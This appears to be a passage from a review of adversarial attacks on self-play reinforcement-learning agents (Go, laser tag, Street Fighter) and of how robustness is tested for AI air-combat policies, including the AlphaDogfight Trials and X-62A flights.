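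In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out by watching. Attackers failed in the original game but succeeded after the researchers added a channel through which each player could send the other one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would have ignored them. Training against two opponents made the aggressor much harder to exploit, and training against 16 worked no better. Population size mattered more in laser tag, probably because laser tag allows more variation than Simple Push, which has only a few broad strategies.

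In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested larger population methods on the arcade game Street Fighter II, with both players using the same character. They froze the highest-rated network from each method (the victim) and trained an attacker against it. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a victim on the left of the screen and the second is for one on the right. Training steps are in millions.

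| Victim's training | Steps | Elo rating | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest opponent only | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's left-hand agent was rated 600 points above the agent trained only against its latest opponent, which corresponds to winning about 97 per cent of games between them. An attacker still beat the league agent 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent against the lower-rated agent. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

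Li, Ding and colleagues conclude that league training and response oracles can improve robustness. They base this on their agents losing slightly less often than the network that most of the methods started from, which lost 99 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the conclusion. The evidence for it is thin, because each method had only three training runs and the differences were a few points.

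The test also put the population methods at a disadvantage, because it attacked one network at a time. Fictitious play's guarantee, for example, applies only to the average of all the versions. A fairer test would draw a network from the finished pool for each fight without telling the attacker which one it faced.

Other defences train the agent against an attacker. AlphaStar does this with its exploiters, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) does it in two-player Atari games, with an exploiter that constantly looks for the main agent's weaknesses. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* (2025), which attacks a victim through bystanders instead of its opponent, reports that a defence called PATROL can stop its attack in a zero-sum game with one attacker and one victim. PATROL requires the defender to have prior knowledge, and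 it collapsed when the number of attackers changed and the attackers trained again.

### Rare blind spots, or too many strategies to cover?

Researchers agree that the attacks work but disagree about what they imply. Some argue that the attacks expose rare blind spots that enough of the right training would remove. Others argue that an attacker will always find a strategy that training did not cover, because any training run covers only part of the possible strategies.

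Some good evidence suggests that further training can make policies harder to exploit. In Go, defending against a known attack needed only a small share of the training games. Wang and colleagues found that the attacker needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate after KataGo's first defence than before, and they think that much more training of this kind might make attacks take too much computing to be practical. In Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) reports that the pool's equilibrium mixture became less exploitable as the pool grew. However, that measurement relies on each new policy's score against the mixture, so a run of weak challengers would produce the same trend.

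Supporters of the second view can point out that new attackers beat the retrained runners, several generations of KataGo, the nine-round version and the transformer. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage in Go, even though it is a favourable setting for defence. It is favourable because the programs are far better than people, the legal moves are few, and playing safely against attacks doesn't require playing worse against everyone else.

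A series of broken defences doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. If a victim had ten separate weaknesses and each defence removed one, new attackers would succeed after each of the first nine defences, just as they would if it had ten thousand. The training time needed for the next attack is more informative, because weaknesses should take longer to find as they become rarer. In Go, that time fell when the victim used little search and rose when it used more. Against the nine-round version at 256 visits, a new attacker was winning over 60 per cent of games after about 500 processor-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker's training stalled after about 1,400 processor-days with hardly any wins, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to deeper search.

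The ring attacks also suggest a problem that neither view fully explains. A human player who understands the idea behind the rings can defend against all the variations, but KataGo seems to have learned each one separately. If so, its main weakness is in generalising from examples rather than in having too few of them, and adding more opponents to its training would be a slow remedy.

The evidence so far favours the second view for plain self-play and for patching one attack at a time. The question is still open for large, varied populations. The Go researchers didn't test them, the laser tag game was tiny, and only the league's left-hand Street Fighter agent was stronger than the game's hardest built-in opponents.

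### What carries over to air combat?

The published test closest to air combat is in *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026), which simulated 25 drones trying to reach a target defended by interceptors and air-defence sites. Jiang trained one swarm against scripted interceptors and another with policy-space response oracles, froze both, and trained new interceptors against each. The interceptors' average reward was −0.39 against the first swarm and 0.24 against the second, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.31, so the test showed no reliable benefit from self-play.

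The test was weak because the self-play swarm almost never completed its mission and also had to learn to follow changing priorities, which the other swarm didn't. The new interceptors also had only 80 training updates. In an earlier version of the experiment, self-play had a roughly tenfold advantage, but this disappeared when Jiang corrected a reward that had led both swarms to stay away from the target. A policy that avoids the fight can look very hard to exploit. Air combat testers should check for this too, since a pilot that always runs away may draw every fight.

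None of the air combat studies trained an enemy aircraft specifically to beat a fixed policy. Han and colleagues switched off parts of a scripted opponent, and Marquis and colleagues trained an adversary that disturbed the aircraft's aerodynamics. But the fictitious self-play results in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* give a lower bound on the exploitability of earlier generations. Generation 3 beat generation 2 in 84.4 per cent of their fights, so if the sides were equal, generation 2's exploitability was at least 0.34, with an uncertainty of about 0.05 because there were few fights. Generation 3 had divided its training among three opponents, so an attacker trained only against generation 2 might have done better. Generation 3 was not tested against a later generation.

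Physics rules out some attacks. An aircraft can't win by lying on the ground, because it loses if it flies too low, just as the sumo attacker lost if it fell. An enemy aircraft's position, velocity and attitude amount to about nine numbers, fewer than either robot's joints provide. By Gleave and colleagues' reasoning, this leaves less room to confuse the victim. But attackers succeeded in laser tag, which is simpler still, and the "Dive and Chase" exploit obeyed the laws of flight. Unlike the blinded runner, a victim in a dogfight can't protect itself by ignoring its opponent.

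Defence is probably harder in air combat than in Go because positions and speeds are continuous. A Go board limits the possible rings of stones, and KataGo still failed to generalise between them. An attacking aircraft can vary its height, speed and timing continuously. However, a small change in an approach usually changes the outcome only slightly, so a flying policy may generalise better between similar attacks than a Go program does. Only experiments could show which effect is stronger.

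Hidden information gives an attacker more options, especially beyond visual range, where one side may not know whether the other has fired a missile. In Simple Push, attackers did far better as the defender, who knew the real target, than as the aggressor, who had to guess it. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender could mislead the aggressor by its movements. A pilot could similarly mislead an opponent by turning as if they had just fired a missile. Radar signals, which a pilot can send without changing course, are roughly comparable to the meaningless symbols in that game.

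Most air combat policies also lack the search that helped KataGo. The Lockheed agent's network, for instance, chose its control movements without looking ahead at how the fight might continue, so it resembles KataGo without search, which lost every game to the ring attack.

In team fights, a policy's weakness may lie in how it responds to its teammates. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a self-play policy for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked that scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. A damaged or badly flown friendly aircraft might expose some such weaknesses by accident, though no real wingman would try to.

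Testing a policy for exploits is unlikely to take too long. For a Lockheed policy that took a month to train, training an attacker would take about a day if it needed the same share of the victim's training as in the robot games, or about four days if it needed the same share as the ring attack. An enemy air force would find training an attacker much harder, because it couldn't fight thousands of practice battles against a policy it didn't possess. But it might not need those battles if it could train against a similar policy of its own. The Go player who beat the KataGo bot had learned how by reading game records.

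## How is robustness tested, and what have human pilots and real flights shown?

Most published tests of air combat policies use opponents much like those in training, so they reveal little about how a policy would do against unfamiliar opponents. AI agents have beaten expert pilots 5–0 in simulation, under rules that suited the agents, and since 2022 they have also controlled real fighter aircraft. The official accounts of those flights describe safe control but give no scores against human pilots.

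### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The win rate during training is the weakest evidence of robustness, because the policy has adapted to the opponents it is beating. The win rate also depends on how the trainer picks those opponents. It can't exceed half in self-play between equal aircraft, however good the policy is, but it can reach 90 per cent against a pool of easy opponents.

Games against earlier versions of a policy can reveal forgetting, especially if developers look at the worst result as well as the average. But a policy and its predecessors usually share blind spots, which these games can't expose.

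In a round-robin among methods, every trained policy fights every other. Because the opponents come from separate training runs, the test can reveal whether a policy has adapted too closely to its own training partner. It does not reveal weaknesses that all the methods share, which are likely if they trained in the same simulator against the same scripts. In the Street Fighter experiments, for example, a purpose-trained attacker beat even the top-rated agent almost every time.

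Held-out opponents directly test how an agent performs against unfamiliar opponents, as long as nobody uses them to make design choices. Pope and colleagues chose their contest entry from 13 versions by wins minus losses in 300 fights. The three test opponents were the first version of the agent and two of its component policies, which resembled rivals' earlier agents. The training pool also held earlier versions and component policies, so these opponents were probably familiar. The chosen version scored 134 and the runner-up 126, but each total is uncertain by about 27, so the order could easily be due to chance.

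A newly trained adversary is the strongest test because it is trained to find the policy's weaknesses. However, it may fail because it trained too little, and a policy it defeats may still do well against ordinary enemies, as KataGo does against Go players who could beat the adversary that beats it. A thorough evaluation therefore needs both held-out opponents and an adversary.

### How a single rating hides a cycle

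An Elo rating reduces a policy's results to one number. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) used Elo ratings to train its own dogfighting agents, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Its training program stored earlier agents and usually picked the higher-rated ones more often as opponents.

Elo predicts the result of a fight from the difference between two ratings, so it can't represent a cycle. In the three-tactic game, all three tactics get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even fight between any two of them, although one beats the other nine times in ten.

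Ratings also depend on who takes part. Suppose a round-robin contains eight policies that play A, one that plays B and one that plays C. C beats all the As and comes top, while B loses to them and comes bottom. The best-fitting Elo ratings put C about 470 points above B, which implies that C should beat B 94 per cent of the time, but it wins only 10 per cent of their fights. A trainer who picked opponents by rating would rarely choose B, the only policy that could expose the weakness of a learner playing C. The full table of results would show the problem without extra fights.

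### How many fights are enough?

If a policy wins a share p of n independent fights, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A win rate of 85 per cent over 1,000 fights is therefore uncertain by about 2.2 percentage points.

The formula doesn't work for a clean sweep in a short match, because it gives a margin of zero for five wins out of five. A better approach is to find the lowest true win rate at which a 5–0 result would still have a 2.5 per cent chance. Solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 0.48, so at 95 per cent confidence a 5–0 result is compatible with a policy that is slightly worse than its opponent. An evenly matched policy would win 5–0 once in 32 matches on average.

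These calculations assume that the fights are independent. If the simulator and both pilots are deterministic, 1,000 fights from the same start will be identical. Pope and colleagues used 50 different starts against each test opponent and played each start from both sides, which cancelled out any advantage in the starting positions.

Neither margin covers opponents outside the test. Suppose a policy's true win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 20 points. If a team tests the policy against ten opponents chosen at random, its average win rate against all such opponents remains uncertain by at least 12 points, however many times it fights each of the ten. Only testing against more opponents would reduce this uncertainty. Real opponents aren't a random sample, so a margin of error also can't account for tactics that nobody thought to include in the test.

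### Separating unfamiliar starts from unfamiliar opponents

A policy can fail because the situation or the opponent is new. A team can distinguish these causes with a small test plan if it sets aside some starting conditions and some opponents before training.

The held-out starts should differ in kind from the training starts, since new draws from the training distribution ρ would be too familiar. The team could train on fights that begin above 3,000 metres and hold out lower ones, or hold out all starts in which the aircraft fly away from each other. The held-out opponents should also have different origins, such as another team's scripts or policies from separate training runs, because the next saved version of a pool member would be too similar.

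After training, the team freezes the policy and runs 1,000 fights for each combination, spread over as many opponents as possible. These made-up win rates show how to read the results.

| | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen starts** | 85% | 60% |
| **Unseen starts** | 80% | 35% |

New starts alone lower the policy's win rate by 5 points, and new opponents alone lower it by 25. If these effects added up, the policy would win 55 per cent of fights where both were new. It wins only 35 per cent, so combining them lowers the rate by another 20 points, with a sampling margin of about 5. The policy might, for instance, handle low fights and diving enemies separately but lose to enemies that dive on it when it is low.

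More varied starts should reduce the first kind of loss, and a more varied opponent pool should reduce the second. To reduce the third, the trainer has to choose starts and opponents together, as MAESTRO does.

However, the unseen opponents may be harder to beat. To check, the team can train a second policy with the two sets of opponents swapped. Suppose that, from seen starts, the second policy wins 70 per cent against the opponents it trained on and 75 per cent against the others. Averaged over both policies, the win rate is 77.5 per cent against familiar opponents and 67.5 per cent against unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliarity then accounts for 10 points of the first policy's 25-point drop, and the other 15 arise because its unseen opponents were harder to beat. The team can run the same check on starts by swapping the seen and unseen sets.

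The team could add a newly trained attacker as a third column. It should also repeat the plan with several training runs, because runs of the same method may produce policies with different weaknesses.

### Unfamiliar aircraft

Two studies have tested policies with aircraft absent from training, flown by the enemy in one study and by the policy in the other.

*TempFuser* (Seong and Shim, 2023) trained an F-16 policy against the F-15E, F-16, F/A-18A and Su-27 in Digital Combat Simulator, a commercial flight simulator. The policy uses a transformer network to combine a dense record of the last few moments with a sparser record of a longer period, which gives it some chance of inferring how its opponent flies.

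The team then tested it against a Su-30. The table compares it with a similar network without the transformer and with the simulator's built-in pilot at its highest skill level, "Ace". The middle column shows the average win rate against the four training aircraft.

| Pilot | Training aircraft | Su-30 |
|---|---|---|
| TempFuser | 90.4% | 86.1% |
| Similar network without transformer | 82.4% | 62.4% |
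| Built-in "Ace" | 28.6% | 9.2% |

The built-in pilot learned nothing from the training fights, so its 19-point drop against the Su-30 suggests that this aircraft is harder to beat. The network without a transformer dropped by about as much, 20 points, so unfamiliarity with the Su-30 may have had little to do with its losses. TempFuser's drop of only 4 points seems more impressive if the Su-30 is a harder opponent.

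But the Su-30 is a development of the Su-27, which TempFuser had already fought. The simulator's built-in tactics controlled all the opponents, so the test changed the enemy's aircraft without introducing a new style of fighting. Every test fight also began with the aircraft facing each other 10,000 feet apart, a distance within the training range. In the test plan above, these results belong close to the "seen starts, seen opponents" cell.

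To test the effect of changing the policy's own aircraft, Sun and Tan trained a policy only in an F-16 and then had it fly four other types in missile duels, with 960 fights in each. The policy chooses changes of heading, height and speed, and a conventional controller turns these into control movements. The table gives the win rates with a controller adjusted to each aircraft and with the F-16's controller left in place. The last column is for a policy trained on all five aircraft, with adjusted controllers.

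| Aircraft flown | F-16 policy, adjusted controller | F-16 policy, F-16 controller | Policy trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% |
| **Average** | **45.5%** | **13.2%** | **52.7%** |

Adjusting the controller recovered most of the lost performance, and training on all five aircraft added only about 7 points more. The policy's choices of where to fly and when to shoot seem to have carried over quite well, as long as the controller translated them into suitable stick movements. Training on all five types also raised the win rate in the F-16, from 52.8 to 65.9 per cent. Sun and Tan caution that they could recover only summary results from these experiments.

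Every fight was against the same rule-based pilot, so the average of 45.5 per cent doesn't measure robustness to new opponents. The average also depends on which aircraft the test includes. When Sun and Tan replaced the policy with another rule-based pilot, that pilot also did best in the F-22.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials gave policies a harder test, because the opponents included other teams' agents and a human pilot. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the contest from September 2019 to August 2020 and selected eight teams. APL built the simulator and supplied opponents at four levels:

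- "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed.
- "Rosie" made small, timed changes of height and speed without reacting to its enemy.
- "Bud" recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. APL's scripted agents could, for instance, slow down sharply to make a pursuer overshoot.
- "AlphaMav0" was a learned policy, trained by self-play against stored versions of itself.

APL gave the teams its own agents to train against before the first event, and kept updating those agents during the contest. The first two events, in late 2019 and January 2020, therefore mostly tested the teams' agents against opponents they could prepare for. The teams' agents first fought one another in May 2020, in an event the organisers added when the pandemic extended the programme.

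The final took place online over three days in August. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and one another on the second. On the third, the top four played knockout matches of 20 fights each from neutral starts. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2. Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2, and Heron then beat PHANG-MAN by 16 to 4.

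Heron's agent finally fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, known by his call sign, Banger. He wore a virtual-reality headset that displayed roughly the same information the agent received. The fights started from neutral positions at different heights, and the agent won all five. According to DeMay and colleagues, it usually won quickly, around when the two aircraft first passed each other.

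The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes how Heron's agent turned straight towards its enemy, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Air Force and Navy training rules normally forbid pilots to face each other directly or to come within 500 feet. The distance rule prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the debris.

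The simulation made this tactic safer and more accurate than it would be in a real aircraft. The agents worked from noise-free data. Two aircraft closing at a combined 900 knots cross the 2,500-foot depth of the gun zone in about 1.6 seconds, and an agent that corrects its aim 50 times a second has a large advantage in that time. The gun zone ended at 500 feet, so flying closer did no further damage to the enemy. But nearly colliding carried no penalty, because only enemy fire and low flying reduced an aircraft's health.

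DARPA acknowledged some of these limits. In its *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek says the AI consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues also list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

The pilot was a better test of unfamiliar tactics than another script because he could adapt. He had watched the earlier matches and tried evasive manoeuvres against Heron's head-on attack. In the fifth fight, he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the turn, which prolonged the fight. He still lost, and he did not fire a shot in the whole match. This suggests the head-on attack wasn't Heron's only way to win.

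Even so, five fights gave the pilot little time to find a weakness, while KataGo's attackers needed huge numbers of practice games. A harder test would give several pilots weeks of practice against a frozen agent and reward them for finding a repeatable way to beat it.

The contest also shows that a 5–0 result does little to separate agents of different strength. PHANG-MAN beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0 as well, but lost the final to Heron 16–4. Those 20 fights are compatible with a true Heron win rate between 56 and 94 per cent, a wide range but entirely above one half.

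### From the simulator to real aircraft

Flying a real aircraft changes P, the rule that determines the next state, which the contest kept fixed. Real air, engines and control surfaces never match a simulator exactly, so a policy could fail in flight even against a familiar opponent.

DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, made its first flights in December 2022 with the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations flew their agents from varying starting conditions against various simulated adversaries, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot aboard. The programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator's results. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which tested its own agents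 on the same aircraft, says the agents manoeuvred while staying within real airspace boundaries.

In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s flown by human pilots. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first in-air tests of AI against a human-piloted F-16 in a dogfight. The first was in September 2023, according to the deputy commandant of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, quoted in The Debrief.

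*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the most detailed official account of the flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then tried offensive ones, and finally flew the aircraft nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that figure is the closing speed, the two aircraft were little more than a second from meeting. Safety pilots could switch off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

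The programme included 21 test flights, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights show that a team can revise learned agents quickly and still fly them safely under supervision. They can't provide a failure rate for any one version, because they didn't all test the same policy.

The next important step was to replace simulated target data with real sensor data. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent on the X-62A used a live infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. Because real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, these flights begin to address a limitation of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which agents had perfect information.

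Lockheed Martin doesn't say how many attempts failed. Even if none did, 27 successes in 27 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 87 per cent. An intercept ends once the aircraft reaches a good tactical position, so it tests only the opening of a fight.

A parallel test programme that month tried stricter safety rules, which stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's full copy of the release. Such rules can prevent a policy from flying into the ground or out of its permitted airspace, regardless of its training, but not from being outmanoeuvred within those limits.

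The Air Force has since extended testing beyond the X-62A. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that F-16s in the VENOM programme began flying from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026. About a month later, an AI agent controlled one in flight while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it. This first phase checked that the aircraft and added equipment worked, and Stassis mentions no combat against another aircraft.

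### Unfamiliar opponents in the air

The flights are good evidence that learned policies can control a real fighter and can manoeuvre close to a crewed aircraft under supervision. They are much weaker evidence of how those policies perform against unfamiliar opponents. The December 2022 flights varied the starting conditions and adversaries, as the test plan requires, but DARPA didn't break down the results in its announcement or say which adversaries the agents had met in training.

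A human pilot in a real F-16 is in principle a held-out opponent, but the official accounts don't give a score for the dogfights or say how freely the pilots could choose their tactics. These omissions may reflect military secrecy more than poor results. They also fit the programme's purpose, since the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot told Kohler that dogfighting was mainly a problem to solve so that AI testing in the air could begin.

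Safety precautions also limit what we can learn from a flight. Heron's agent sometimes passed its enemies at 100 feet, but the closest reported approach in the flights was 2,000 feet, so they didn't reproduce the tactic that won the contest. An opponent who tried to lure the AI towards the ground, as in "Dive and Chase", would probably trigger a safety rule or make the safety pilot take over before anyone learned whether the trick worked.

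Simulated adversaries could avoid this problem. A team could train an attacker in the simulator against a frozen copy of the agent, then load the attacker onto the X-62A as one of its simulated opponents. The real aircraft would have to respond to the attack, with no second aircraft to hit. For attacks near the ground, the team could set an artificial floor thousands of feet up and count any descent below it as a crash.
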